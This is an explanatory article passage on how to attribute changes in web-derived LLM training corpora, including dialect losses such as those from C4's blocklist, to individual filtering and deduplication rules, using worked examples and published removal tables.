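# Attributing changes in a training corpus to individual curation rules

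## What does it mean to say that one rule changed a corpus?

Developers of large language models first train them on a very large body of text, called the training corpus, much of which comes from the public web. They rarely use this text as is, and instead apply many curation rules before training. A curation rule is any test that removes, keeps, scores or edits documents, such as a length limit, a list of forbidden words, a language detector or a quality score. The resulting corpus often has a different mix of dialects, topics and regions from the original text. Attributing the change means working out how much of it each rule caused.

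A rule can shift a corpus in ways nobody intended, as when a filter based on a list of obscene words removes much of the text in a dialect. Fixing the shift requires knowing which rule caused it, because loosening a different rule will not undo it.

A rule that disfavours a dialect did not necessarily cause the dialect's decline in a corpus, because other rules in the same pipeline may disfavour it too. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English (which the paper calls African American Language, or AAL) than White Mainstream English.

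### From web pages to a corpus

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots that goes back to 2007. For October 2026 alone, Common Crawl announced 2.16 billion pages, or about 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. The pages arrive as HTML, so a program called an extractor separates the readable text from menus, scripts and markup. The choice of extractor can greatly affect how much text is kept. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ran three extractors over the same 10,000 archive files. Two of them each produced about 279 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the third produced only 137 billion.

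The raw pool is the set of documents before any of the rules under study has been applied, so it depends on which rules those are. C4, an English web corpus from 2020 that many later projects reused, has an uncleaned version, but Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) explain in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that this version already contains only pages that a detector identified as English. Anyone who uses it as the raw pool can study the effects of C4's other rules, but not of the language rule. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German language model whose developers check the language label during the download, so pages in other languages never enter their pool.

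*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard reason for filtering: web text contains a lot of boilerplate and gibberish, which can harm a model trained on it. The filtering rules are mostly simple.

A language rule uses a classifier to estimate how likely a document is to be English and drops documents that score below a threshold. The threshold was 0.99 in C4 and is 0.65 in FineWeb, which uses a different classifier. Several of the common length, repetition and stop-word rules come from the pipeline for the Gopher language model, and *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) describes them. The length rule keeps pages of between 50 and 100,000 words. The stop-word rule keeps pages that contain at least two of eight very common English words ("the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have", "with"), on the assumption that ordinary prose will almost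 always do so. The repetition rules drop a page if, for example, more than 30% of its lines are duplicates.

Blocked-word rules are blunter. C4 discards a whole document if it contains a single word from a fixed list, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions. The German pipeline uses a ratio instead, so that one isolated profanity does not remove a long page. Quality rules often rely on a classifier trained to distinguish reference text, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages, and they keep what resembles the reference.

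*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, for the language models of that name, these kinds of rules reduced a pool of roughly 250 billion documents to 38.7 billion, or 15.1%. Deduplication, the removal of repeated copies, then cut that number much further. It differs somewhat from the other rules because whether it removes a copy depends on which other copies are still in the pool.

### Flags and flag patterns

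A flag is a record that a given rule, run on its own, would remove a given document. The rule may not be the one that actually removed the document, since another rule may have come earlier in the pipeline. A document's flag pattern is the set of all rules that flag it. For example, a short page containing a swear word might have the pattern "blocklist and length". Here, a filter is a rule that removes documents, and a pass-all filter is a combined filter that keeps a document only if no rule flags it.

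Flag patterns matter because documents often have more than one flag. Lucy and colleagues report how many of their sampled web pages each Gopher rule, or group of rules, would remove: 20.1% for length, 13.4% for repetition, 9.7% for stop words, and smaller figures for five others. These percentages add up to about 49%, but the rules together removed only 28.3% of the pages by organisations and 25.9% of those by individuals, because several rules flag the same documents. For example, a page with almost no text fails the length rule and probably also the stop-word rule, which requires two of eight stop words.

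Researchers can only see this if somebody keeps the flags, or at least the measurements behind them. They can't see it in a corpus released only in filtered form, because no rule flagged any of the documents left in it. RedPajama-V2 instead provides 84 unfiltered Common Crawl snapshots, with quality signals attached to each document. *RedPajama* (2024) lists these signals, which include the number of characters, the language score, and a measure of how predictable the text is to a language model trained on Wikipedia. Anyone can recover a rule's flags by applying its threshold to the relevant signal.

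When a document must pass every rule to be kept, the order of the rules does not affect which documents survive. *Olmo 3* describes its heuristic filters as "commutative" for this reason, and recommends running the slow language detector late simply because fewer documents then reach it. *From Data to Device* also orders its steps by how much computation they need.

However, the argument assumes that each rule is applied to the original document, and some rules edit documents. The FLUX pipeline deletes boilerplate lines from a page, then rejects the page if the deletions removed more than 5% of its tokens. On the raw pool, the second filter alone would remove nothing, because no lines would have been deleted. It removes pages only in combination with the first rule, which is called complementarity. Overlap and complementarity are both forms of interaction, meaning that a rule's effect depends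 on which other rules are active.

### Documents removed, removal rate and share

People who say that a rule "removed a lot of" some group may mean any of three things, which can give very different impressions of the same change. C4's blocklist is a useful example because the corpus exists both with and without it. The corpus has about 395 million documents without the blocklist and 365 million with it. Deas and colleagues ran a dialect classifier over both versions and found 447,032 documents in African American English in the larger one and 280,604 in the smaller.

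The blocklist's effect on African American English looks negligible when measured by documents removed, but large when measured by removal rate, the fraction of a group's own documents that a rule removes. The blocklist removed about 166,000 documents in the dialect, roughly half of one percent of the 30 million or so it removed in total. The removal rate was about 37% for the dialect, compared with 7.6% for the corpus as a whole. The dialect's share of the corpus fell from 0.113% to 0.077%.

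Dodge and colleagues had earlier reported removal rates of 42% for African American English and 6.2% for White-aligned English. They used the same blocklist and dialect classifier, so the gap between 42% and 37% presumably comes from details of processing. Both figures are rates for documents that the classifier labels as African American English, and its error rate is substantial. When Deas and colleagues had native speakers read a sample of the C4 texts, the readers found identifiable features of the dialect in fewer than half of them, at every level of classifier confidence.

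The share needs more care than the other two quantities, because it depends on what happens to every other group as well. For rules that remove whole documents, the relation is:

share after = share before × (1 − the group's removal rate) ÷ (1 − the overall removal rate)

A group's share of the corpus falls only if the group loses a larger fraction of its documents than the pool as a whole does. If a pipeline removes 87% of all documents and a group loses only 80% of its own, the group's share grows by about half. A small final share also doesn't show that a particular rule caused it. African American English makes up well under 0.1% of the finished C4, and the blocklist removes documents in the dialect at a high rate, but without the blocklist the share would still be only 0.11%. Most of the dialect's scarcity comes from its scarcity on the web or from other rules.

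The measured effect of a rule also depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. Dodge and colleagues give the size of C4 as 198 billion tokens without the blocklist and 156 billion with it. The blocklist removes 21% of tokens but only 7.6% of documents, because the documents it removes average around 1,400 tokens and the ones that remain around 430. This is roughly what one would expect, since a single listed word triggers the rule and a long document is more likely to contain one. Removal rates here refer to documents unless tokens are specified.

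### A worked example

Real pipelines have too many rules and too few published flag patterns for anyone to check the arithmetic by hand, so a small invented example is useful. In this example, the raw pool has 1,000 documents, 100 of them in dialect A. Three rules, none of which edits the documents, form a pass-all filter: a blocklist (B), a length rule (L) and a stop-word rule (S).

| Flag pattern | Dialect A | Others | All documents |
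|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| L only | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| S only | 5 | 36 | 41 |
| B and L | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B and S | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| L and S | 5 | 36 | 41 |
| None | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The filter removes the 220 flagged documents and keeps the other 780. It removes fewer documents from dialect A (40) than from the rest of the corpus (180), but at a higher rate, 40% compared with 20%. Dialect A's share of the corpus therefore falls from 10% to 60/780, or 7.69%.

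No document has all three flags, but 56 have two. Documents with two flags make up half of those that dialect A loses (20 of 40) and a fifth of those that the other dialects lose (36 of 180). It is not obvious which rule removed these 56 documents, and attribution methods differ in how they treat them.

### Three "what if" questions

To say that a rule removed a certain number of documents is to compare the corpus with and without that rule. This comparison doesn't specify which other rules are in effect. There are three common ways to specify this.

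A rule's standalone removal is the number of documents it would remove from the raw pool if it were the only rule. In the worked example, it is the sum of every row of the table in which the rule appears: 28 + 10 + 5 = 43 documents for the blocklist, 95 + 10 + 41 = 146 for the length rule, and 41 + 5 + 41 = 87 for the stop-word rule. These add up to 276, although only 220 documents are gone, because the 56 documents flagged by two rules are each counted twice.

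In actual pipelines, the sum of the rules' separate removals can overshoot by far more. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied three rules separately to the same sample of Common Crawl. The English filter removed 71.8% of the tokens, the repetition filter 54.7% and the stop-word filter 49.6%, which sum to 176% of the pool. If the three rules had flagged documents independently, about 6% of the tokens would have survived all of them. But 13% survived a combined filter that contained these three and several more, so the rules must overlap heavily.

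Suppose instead that the whole pipeline is running and somebody switches off one rule. The documents that come back are the rule's leave-one-out removal. These are the documents that only this rule flags: 28 for the blocklist, 95 for the length rule and 41 for the stop-word rule. The three counts sum to 164, which is 56 short of the true total. A short document with a swear word, for example, stays out if either the blocklist or the length rule is switched off alone, because the other rule still removes it, so it counts towards neither. The two versions of C4 differ only in the blocklist, so the 30 million documents that separate them are the blocklist's leave-one-out removal.

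The remaining possibility, sequential removal, is to count what each rule removed when the pipeline ran, from whatever the earlier rules had left. In the order B, L, S, the blocklist removes 43 documents. The length rule flags 146 but removes only 136, because the blocklist has already removed the other 10. The stop-word rule then removes the 41 documents that only it flags. In the order S, L, B, the stop-word rule removes 87, the length rule 105 and the blocklist 28.

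| Count | B | L | S | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 43 | 146 | 87 | 276 |
| Leave-one-out | 28 | 95 | 41 | 164 |
| Sequential, order B, L, S | 43 | 136 | 41 | 220 |
| Sequential, order S, L, B | 28 | 105 | 87 | 220 |

Only the sequential counts add up to the 220 documents that disappeared. They do so whatever order the rules run in, because each removed document is counted once, under the first rule to flag it. Reordering the rules can change which rule that is, but it doesn't change the final corpus. The stop-word rule's count, for example, rises from 41 to 87 between two pipelines with identical output.

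A rough comparison suggests how large the effect can be in practice. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, the English filter ran after the length, symbol and repetition rules and removed 2.4% of the pool. When Mohri and colleagues ran an English filter from the same family of pipelines by itself, it removed 71.8%. One figure counts documents and the other tokens, and the pools differ, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the 2.4% is not evidence that the language rule hardly affects which pages can enter the corpus.

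All three counts measure how many documents a rule flags that no rule in a chosen set of other rules also flags. Standalone removal uses an empty set, leave-one-out removal uses all the other rules, and sequential removal uses the rules that come earlier in some order. A rule's sequential count therefore equals its standalone count when it runs first and its leave-one-out count when it runs last. The blocklist's count is 43 if it runs first, 28 if it runs last, and 33 or 38 if it runs in the middle, depending on whether the length or stop-word rule runs before it.

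The appropriate background depends on the purpose. For a developer who wants to use the blocklist in a new pipeline with no other rules, the relevant number is 43. For one considering deleting it from the present pipeline, the relevant number is 28, because that many documents would return. Someone who wants to account for all 220 documents needs counts that add up to that total, and has to either accept the order in which the pipeline ran the rules or average over every possible order, as the Shapley value does.

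## What do pipeline logs show, and why does the order of the rules matter?

Most published figures for individual curation rules are sequential counts, because a pipeline can produce them with almost no extra work. It counts the documents that enter and leave each stage, and the developers report the differences in a table.

Some programs also keep an early-exit log within stages that contain several rules. They stop testing a document at the first rule it fails and record which rule that was. Stopping early saves computation, but it reduces the document's flag pattern to a single flag. A removal table has the same limitation at the level of stages. A document that fails at the third stage never reaches the fourth, so the table can't show whether it would have failed there too.

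### Two removal tables

*Olmo 3* gives a full table of the rules that cut its web pool from 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, before deduplication. The version below adds a fourth column showing each step's removals as a share of the documents that reached it, calculated backwards from the 38.7 billion that remained.

| Step, in order | Documents removed (billions) | % of pool | % of documents reaching the step | % of running time |
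|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL filters | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.68 |
| Length filters | 103.4 | 40.42 | 41 | 8.03 |
| Symbol filters | 56.5 | 22.1 | 38 | 4.13 |
| Internal repetition | 32.1 | 12.53 | 34 | 31.41 |
| Line modifiers | 7.1 | 2.79 | 12 | 10.0 |
| English filter | 6.2 | 2.44 | 11 | 14.3 |
| Sentence rules (MADLAD-400) | 9.3 | 3.65 | 19 | 5.87 |
| Quality classifiers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 24.58 |

The length filters removed 41% of the documents that reached them, and the symbol filters, which drop pages with too few alphanumeric characters, removed 38%. As a share of the whole pool, the length filters removed almost twice as much, mainly because they ran on nearly all of it, while the symbol filters ran only on what was left.

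The zero in the last row presumably means that the classifiers only attached quality scores at this stage. The Olmo developers later used these scores to decide which web documents to repeat and which to leave out of the training mix, so the scores affect the final corpus in ways the table doesn't show.

The FLUX pipeline has 13 stages, with language detection near the front. Gowtham and colleagues ran it on 10,000 archive files from a 2025 crawl and reported how many documents and tokens each stage removed. They give percentages only for tokens, so the document percentages below come from their document counts, which total 235.4 million.

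| Stage, in order | Documents removed | % of documents | % of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL filters (four stages) | 15,341 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Deletion of URLs and extra newlines (edit) | none | 0 | 0.02 |
| Language detection | 156,394,512 | 66.4 | 80.96 |
| Gopher quality rules | 12,636,392 | 5.4 | 1.37 |
| Character-ratio rules ("Nemo") | 191,825 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Gopher repetition rules | 14,878,941 | 6.3 | 4.57 |
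| Custom quality rules | 6,825,719 | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| Line-level cleaning (mostly edits) | 1,163 | <0.01 | 0.32 |
| Word removal ratio | 6,500,968 | 2.8 | 0.70 |
| Kept | 37,947,106 | 16.1 | 8.84 |

(The pages that fail language detection go to a separate multilingual collection, but they leave the English corpus all the same.)

In a sequential table, the removals and the survivors should add up to the starting pool. Neither table adds up exactly. The Olmo 3 counts add up to 255.6 billion documents, 3 billion more than the stated pool, and about 2% of FLUX's tokens appear neither in a removal row nor in the final corpus. These gaps are too small to affect anything below.

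### What an early-exit log leaves out

FLUX's Gopher quality stage tests each document on word count, word length, symbols, bullet points, ellipses, alphabetic words and stop words, and exits at the first failure. The log has eight rows because it separates pages with too few words from pages with too many. The eight document counts add up to exactly 12,636,392, the total for the stage, because each rejected document is counted only under the first test it fails. The log therefore doesn't record which documents would fail more than one test. For example, a ten-word page with no stop words appears once, under "too few words" if the word count runs first.

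That row accounts for 9.0 million documents, or 71% of the stage's removals, while the stop-word row accounts for 406,323. The stop-word test comes last in the paper's list of criteria. If the program follows that order, the 406,323 documents are only those that failed this test after passing the language detector, the URL filters and every other Gopher quality test.

A rule can even have no removals. FLUX's later custom filter requires at least 50 tokens, but the filter's two other rules account for all of its 6,825,719 removals. This is likely because the Gopher stage had already removed every page with fewer than 50 words, and a page with 50 words has at least about 50 tokens. The 50-token rule would presumably remove millions of pages if it were run alone on the raw pool.

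The paper on the same team's earlier pipeline, *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025), lists how many tokens each of 24 filters removed from an input of 3.6 billion. It labels the figures sequential, but they add up to about 3.9 billion, or 109% of the input. That is impossible if each row counts only tokens that the earlier rows had left, so at least some of the counts must overlap. The text also says the repetition rules run after the quality rules, while the table lists most of the repetition rules first. A reader can't tell which rows are standalone removals and which are sequential.

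### The same rule in different pipelines

Several of these pipelines share rules. The table below follows two of those rules across pipelines: an English filter and the rule that requires at least two very common English words.

| Rule | Where it ran | What came before it | Removed or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English filter | FLUX | URL filters | 80.96% of tokens (66.4% of documents) |
| English filter | Mohri and colleagues | Nothing | 71.8% of tokens |
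| English filter | Blu-WERP | Stop-word-based text extraction, URL filter | 4.00% of tokens |
| English filter | Olmo 3 | URL, length, symbol and repetition filters, line edits | 2.44% of documents |
| Stop-word rule | Mohri and colleagues | Nothing | 49.6% of tokens |
| Stop-word rule | Lucy and colleagues | English screening | 9.7% of pages |
| Stop-word rule | Blu-WERP | Stop-word-based text extraction, then possibly many filters | 0.05% of tokens |
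| Stop-word rule | FLUX | English filter, probably the other Gopher quality tests | 0.03% of tokens (0.17% of documents) |

The figures range from 2% to 81% for the English filter and from 0.03% to 50% for the stop-word rule. Some of that variation is unrelated to the order of the rules. Some rows count documents and others count tokens, the crawls date from different years, and different programs extracted the text. FLUX counts tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, which was built mainly on English text and splits many other languages into more pieces, so it probably inflates the share of tokens in non-English pages.

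The stop-word rule also varies between papers. Mohri and colleagues describe it as two occurrences of words from the list, so a page that uses "to" twice would pass. Lucy and colleagues require two different words from the list. Their sample is also unusual because it contains one page from each of 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page.

Comparing two figures gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter. The English filter in FLUX ran after only the URL filters, which had removed 15,341 of 235 million documents, so its 80.96% is very nearly a standalone figure. Mohri and colleagues' 71.8% is a standalone figure by design. The nine-point gap must therefore come almost entirely from differences in the samples, the extraction, the tokenizers and the filter settings. Such differences can plausibly turn 72% into 81%, but they are very unlikely to reduce either figure to 2%.

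FLUX and Olmo 3 can also be compared in the same unit, because both report document counts. Both filter for English using the same language detector (fastText's lid.176) and the same threshold (0.65). The filter removed 66.4% of all documents in FLUX and 2.44% in Olmo 3. Part of the difference arises because only about 54 billion of Olmo 3's documents were left when the English filter ran. If the earlier rules had removed English and non-English pages at the same rate, the filter would still have removed around two thirds of those 54 billion, but it removed only 11%. Unless the two pools started with very different mixes of languages, the length, symbol and repetition filters must have removed non-English pages at a much higher rate than English ones.

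For the stop-word rule, the figures from FLUX and from Lucy and colleagues are the most comparable, because both can be expressed as a share of documents that had already passed an English screen. Lucy and colleagues ran every rule on every page, and the stop-word rule flagged 9.7%. FLUX's log lists 0.5% of the 79 million documents that passed its English screen under this rule. FLUX's screen was stricter (a score of 0.65 rather than 0.5), which explains some of the difference. Early exit probably explains much of the rest, because the log would already have listed the shortest pages under "too few words".

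### Why the rules catch the same pages

A page in Russian will normally fail both the language detector and the stop-word rule, because it contains none of the eight English words. A page in Japanese may fail the length rule as well. Japanese does not put spaces between words, so a program that counts words by splitting text at spaces finds only a handful on a page of normal length. The log records each page's removal under the first rule it fails.

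This also explains the low figures in Blu-WERP. Its text extractor, jusText, uses stop words to separate real paragraphs from menus and other clutter, and as a side effect it drops most text that isn't in the expected language. That left little for the later English filter to remove. The removal table has no row for the extractor, so it doesn't count the pages the extractor dropped.

Something similar may have happened in Olmo 3. Its pipeline closely follows that of DCLM, an open project for comparing ways to filter web text, and DCLM's heuristic filters include the stop-word rule that Mohri and colleagues tested. The Olmo 3 table has no row for this rule. If the developers ran it, its removals are counted in another row and may well include many pages that the English filter would otherwise have removed.

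A sequential table therefore gives only a range for how much a rule would remove on its own. The rule would remove at least the documents it removed in sequence, and at most those plus everything that earlier rules removed. For the English filter in Olmo 3, the range is 2.4% to 81% of the pool. The range is much narrower for a rule near the front of the pipeline, which makes FLUX's figure for the same filter more informative.

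### Which steps can change places

*Olmo 3* calls its heuristic filters commutative, meaning that the final corpus is the same whatever order they run in, but the figures in the removal table still depend on which rules run first.

In the invented pool of 1,000 documents, dialect A loses 40 documents whatever the order of the rules, but the order changes how many the log lists under each rule. If the blocklist runs first, followed by the length and stop-word rules, the log lists 25 of the 40 under the blocklist, 10 under length and 5 under stop words. In the reverse order, it lists 15 under stop words, 15 under length and 10 under the blocklist. A reader of the first log would conclude that the blocklist caused most of the dialect's losses, and a reader of the second would conclude that it mattered least, even though the two corpora are identical.

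Developers usually run the fastest rules first to save compute, so those rules tend to get the credit for removals. In Olmo 3, the URL, length and symbol filters used about 14% of the running time and accounted for three quarters of the removals.

The final corpus is only approximately independent of the order of the steps in the Olmo 3 table, because the line modifiers edit text. They delete lines with too many digits or with phrases such as "items in cart", then drop any document that has almost nothing left. Suppose a page has 60 words, 15 of them in such lines, and the length filter requires at least 50. The length filter keeps the page if it runs first, but removes it if the line modifiers have already cut it to 45 words. The English filter also runs after the edits, so it scores slightly different text than it would have at the start.

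FLUX has what looks like a clear case of an edit disabling a later rule. An early stage deletes web addresses from the text. A later one rejects documents in which web addresses make up more than 20% of the characters, and it has no removals to its name, presumably because there were no addresses left to count. The equivalent rule in Blu-WERP did remove a little text, 0.04% of tokens. (FLUX's line cleaning has the opposite effect on the rule after it.)

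The result also depends on whether deduplication runs before or after the other rules, because deduplication keeps only one copy, which another rule may then remove. Suppose the same article appears on two websites, one of which is on the URL blocklist. If the URL filter runs first, the copy on the other site survives. If deduplication runs first and keeps the blocklisted copy, the URL filter then removes it and the article disappears from the corpus. Near-copies raise the same problem for rules about content, since a swear word in one page's footer can cause a filter to remove that copy but not the other.

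The order of the documents can matter too. FLUX drops a paragraph if more than 80% of its short word sequences have appeared in the text processed so far, so it is more likely to keep the first copy than later ones.

*Olmo 3* provides an extreme example of a deduplication step that is logged as removing many documents but has little effect on how much text is left. The developers first removed exact copies, which cut the corpus from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and then removed near-copies, which left 9.8 billion. They note that the first step was technically redundant, because the second would also have caught exact copies, and that they included it because it took far less computation. The log therefore records about 26 billion removals for the first step, but its leave-one-out removal is close to zero, because skipping it would have left almost the same amount of text. Skipping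 it might have changed which copy of a document survived, since the first step kept an arbitrary copy and the second kept the most recent.

Steps that keep a fixed percentage of documents, such as the best-scoring tenth, are a third kind that does not commute, because the documents they keep depend on what earlier steps have removed.

### Recording every flag before removing anything

The remedy is to draw a random sample of the raw pool, run every rule on every document in it, and store the results before removing anything. If the rules only remove documents, knowing which rules flagged each document is enough to calculate the standalone, leave-one-out and sequential counts for any order of the rules.

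Running every filtering step on a sample of one in a thousand of Olmo 3's documents would cost about $45. The actual filtering took about 1,030 hours on large cloud machines and cost roughly $11,300. Running every step on all the documents would have cost perhaps four times as much, because the slow steps would also have had to process the documents removed earlier, which made up most of the pool. This estimate assumes that a removed document takes as long to test as a surviving one.

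A sample of that size would contain about 250 million documents, far more than are needed to answer most questions. A sample of one million would include about 1,000 documents in a dialect that makes up 0.1% of the pool, enough to estimate the dialect's removal rate to within about three percentage points.

Storing the measurement behind a flag is better than storing only the flag, because developers change thresholds. *RedPajama*'s stored signals, for example, include each document's length before and after line-level deduplication, so a user can check whether a page would have failed a length rule only because deduplication shortened it. Other teams can also apply their own cut-offs to the signals. *LiLiuM* (2024), a report on language models that eBay built for e-commerce, lists the ones its developers chose, including a language score above 0.65, more than 200 characters, and a stop-word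 fraction above zero.

Some data-processing software makes this easier by measuring documents separately from filtering them. The filters in *Data-Juicer* (2023), a processing system for language-model data, compute a document's statistics in one step and decide whether to keep it in another, so the statistics are available for the whole dataset. NVIDIA's NeMo Curator has a filter that scores and removes documents in one step, and saving the score is optional, according to NVIDIA's *Classifier and Heuristic Quality Filtering*. A chain of such filters would leave a full set of scores only on the documents that pass them all. NVIDIA also documents a separate filter that uses scores already in the metadata, so a developer can score everything first and remove documents afterwards.

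If a pipeline has already run, the next best option is to have kept the rejected documents, each with the name of the rule that removed it. The names alone are only an early-exit log, but with the text, someone can run the remaining rules and fill in the missing flags.

For edits, the sample should include each rule's measurements on the text before and after the change. For deduplication, a small random sample isn't useful by itself because it will miss most of a document's copies, so developers have to match copies across the whole pool. Olmo 3's pipeline computed a 128-bit hash, a kind of fingerprint of the text, for each document during filtering. A hash like this would be enough to count exact copies if the developers recorded it before removing anything.

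Researchers in data management have built more general tools for recording provenance, the history of each piece of data. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-Grained Provenance* (Chapman, Lauro and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that compares the input and output of every step and records which step created, used or deleted each value. The system handles tables rather than web text. Its deletion records would have the same gap as an early-exit log, because they name the step that deleted a value but not any later steps that would also have deleted it.

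mlinspect, which Grafberger (2024) describes in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*, comes closer to the question of who loses out. It reads a pipeline's Python code, works out the sequence of operations, and inserts code that tracks how each one changes the proportions of sensitive groups in the data. The user doesn't have to rewrite anything, provided that the pipeline uses common libraries such as pandas and scikit-learn. The result is in effect a removal table broken down by group, so it depends on the order of the operations in the same way, and Grafberger notes as a limitation that mlinspect screens operations one at a time. His second tool, mlwhatif, changes the pipeline and runs the variants, reusing the intermediate results that they share to save time.

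## What does switching off one rule at a time reveal?

To measure a rule's leave-one-out removal, a developer builds the corpus twice, once with every rule on and once with that rule off, and compares the results. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the raw pool. Both runs must start from the same documents, and each document needs an identifier (such as its URL) and a group label that stay the same throughout.
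2. Run the full pipeline and record which documents survive.
3. Switch off one rule, change nothing else, and run the pipeline again.
4. Match the two corpora by identifier. For each group, count the documents that appear in only one of them, and compare the group's share in both.

With a pass-all filter, stored flag patterns make the second run unnecessary. In the invented pool of 1,000 documents, the results are:

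| Rule switched off | Dialect A documents returned | Other documents returned | Dialect A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 7.69% |
| Blocklist | 10 | 18 | 8.66% |
| Length | 5 | 90 | 7.43% |
| Stop words | 5 | 36 | 7.92% |

Dropping the blocklist returns the fewest documents but raises dialect A's share the most. Dropping the length rule lowers the share, because only 5 of the 95 returning documents are in the dialect. The length rule disfavours dialect A when it runs alone, removing 20% of the dialect's documents and 14% of the others. But the other two rules also flag 15 of the 20 dialect A documents that it flags, so those 15 stay out when only the length rule is dropped.

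### Decisions to make before the second run

"Change nothing else" is ambiguous if a pipeline does more than test each document separately. Deduplication is probably the most awkward case. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first applied a language filter and several quality rules, then searched each crawl for near-copies. Their program grouped similar documents into clusters and kept one random document from each. Two documents went into the same cluster if both matched a third, even if they didn't match each other.

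Suppose pages X and Y both match page Z but not each other, and a quality rule removes Z before deduplication. X and Y then both survive. If the developer switches the quality rule off, Z returns and links X and Y into one cluster, and the program keeps only one of the three pages. Switching the rule off therefore makes the corpus one page smaller, even though the rule itself had removed a page.

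A developer who wants to know what corpus they would get without the rule should rerun deduplication and accept the side effects. Choosing the surviving copy in a repeatable way, for example by a hash of its URL, helps keep pages from appearing in only one of the two corpora by chance. The problem doesn't arise for rules that run after deduplication, such as FineWeb's later quality rules.

Switching off one rule can also change the cutoffs that other rules use. *FineWeb2* (2025), which adapts the FineWeb pipeline to other languages, keeps some cutoffs fixed for every language, such as a 10% limit on characters in duplicate lines, and tunes others, such as the limits on average word length. A fixed cutoff stays the same when the developer switches off another rule, but one fitted to the text the other rules left may change, and one that keeps a set percentage of documents usually will.

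Even a cutoff that looks fixed may depend on another rule. To design FineWeb's last set of rules, Penedo and colleagues compared two versions of a 2013 crawl, one deduplicated by itself and the other also deduplicated against all later crawls. The second version was noticeably worse, so they looked for values of document statistics that were more common in it. One result was a rule that drops documents in which at most 12% of lines end with punctuation. If a developer switched off deduplication and refitted this cutoff the same way, the two versions would be identical, so comparing them could not produce a cutoff. Keeping the cutoff at 12% at least isolates the direct effect of deduplication.

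When a rule that edits text is switched off, the later rules should run on the unedited text. C4, for example, deletes every line that doesn't end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. Without this rule, menus and headings would stay in the page. Some pages might return because they now have enough sentences, while others might disappear because a menu contains a blocked word. Much of the restored text would be in pages that were already in the corpus, so the comparison should count tokens rather than documents.

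Token counts for both corpora must come from the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and preferably one built from neither corpus. Google's engineers made C4 to train a model called T5, and they built T5's tokenizer from filtered text. Dodge and colleagues note that it therefore splits "sex" into two pieces. Counting with it would slightly exaggerate how many tokens the blocklist removes.

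Some published tests replace a component instead of switching it off. *CuraWeb* (2026) compares its full filtering with a purely rule-based version and reports that the full version retains about twice as much high-quality data. Deleting a document filter can't shrink a corpus, so the rule-based version presumably has stricter rules of its own. The result depends on the replacement as much as on the component. *CuraWeb* judges both versions by the scores of models trained on them, but those scores don't show which groups of documents came back.

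### The C4 blocklist

The best-known leave-one-out comparison concerns C4's blocklist. The list contains over 400 words and, according to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, came from engineers at Shutterstock. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) introduced C4 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* and filtered it with the English version of the list.

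The Allen Institute for AI later published C4 in several versions, one of which is "exactly the same" as the standard version except that this filter is off. Comparing the two shows that the filter removed about 30 million documents (8%) and 21% of the tokens, as mentioned earlier.

The difference of 30 million documents is a net figure. An early copy of the build script, hosted on Hugging Face, runs the blocklist before deduplication and the language filter. C4's deduplication keeps only one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurs more than once. If a page with a blocked word shares a passage with a page without one, then switching the blocklist off brings back the first page, and deduplication could keep the passage there and remove it from the second. The second page would then be shorter in the larger corpus, and might drop out of it. The published totals aren't enough to work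 out how often this happened.

To compare the versions by dialect, Dodge and colleagues used a classifier trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, together with US census data on race and ethnicity. It gives each document a probability for each of four categories, and they assigned the document to the most likely one. (The labels contain many errors.)

| Dialect label | Documents removed by the blocklist |
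|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

These figures are slightly inconsistent. The four removal rates, weighted by group size, should average to the overall rate, but they average about 6.3%, while the document counts give 7.6%. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The error is most likely in the White-aligned rate, because that label covers 97.8% of the finished corpus and errors in the small groups would barely affect the average. If the true White-aligned rate were 7.5%, the rate for African American English would still be more than five times as high.

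The blocklist was meant to remove offensive and sexual text, so Dodge and colleagues also looked at what the excluded pages were about. They sorted a random sample of 100,000 excluded pages into 50 clusters by the words they contained. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming or infant care. Some consisted of hate speech, so the remaining 69% of pages can't all be counted as mistakes.

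Dodge and colleagues also searched for 22 patterns that mention an identity, such as a religion, race or sexual orientation, and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Words for sexual orientations had the strongest association. The researchers read a random sample of 50 excluded documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay" and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be non-offensive or non-sexual. With so few documents, either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text.

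All these results describe pages that only the blocklist kept out. A page of pornographic search terms with no complete sentences would fail C4's punctuation and sentence rules anyway, so it couldn't appear in the sample of excluded pages. If someone ran the blocklist alone on the raw pool, sexual pages might make up more than 31% of what it removed. But the 31% is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to drop the blocklist from C4, because it describes the pages that would return.

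### Why a recount found 37% instead of 42%

Deas and colleagues used the same classifier in 2025 and found a loss of 37%, lower than the earlier 42%. They don't discuss why, but the published figures suggest a possible reason.

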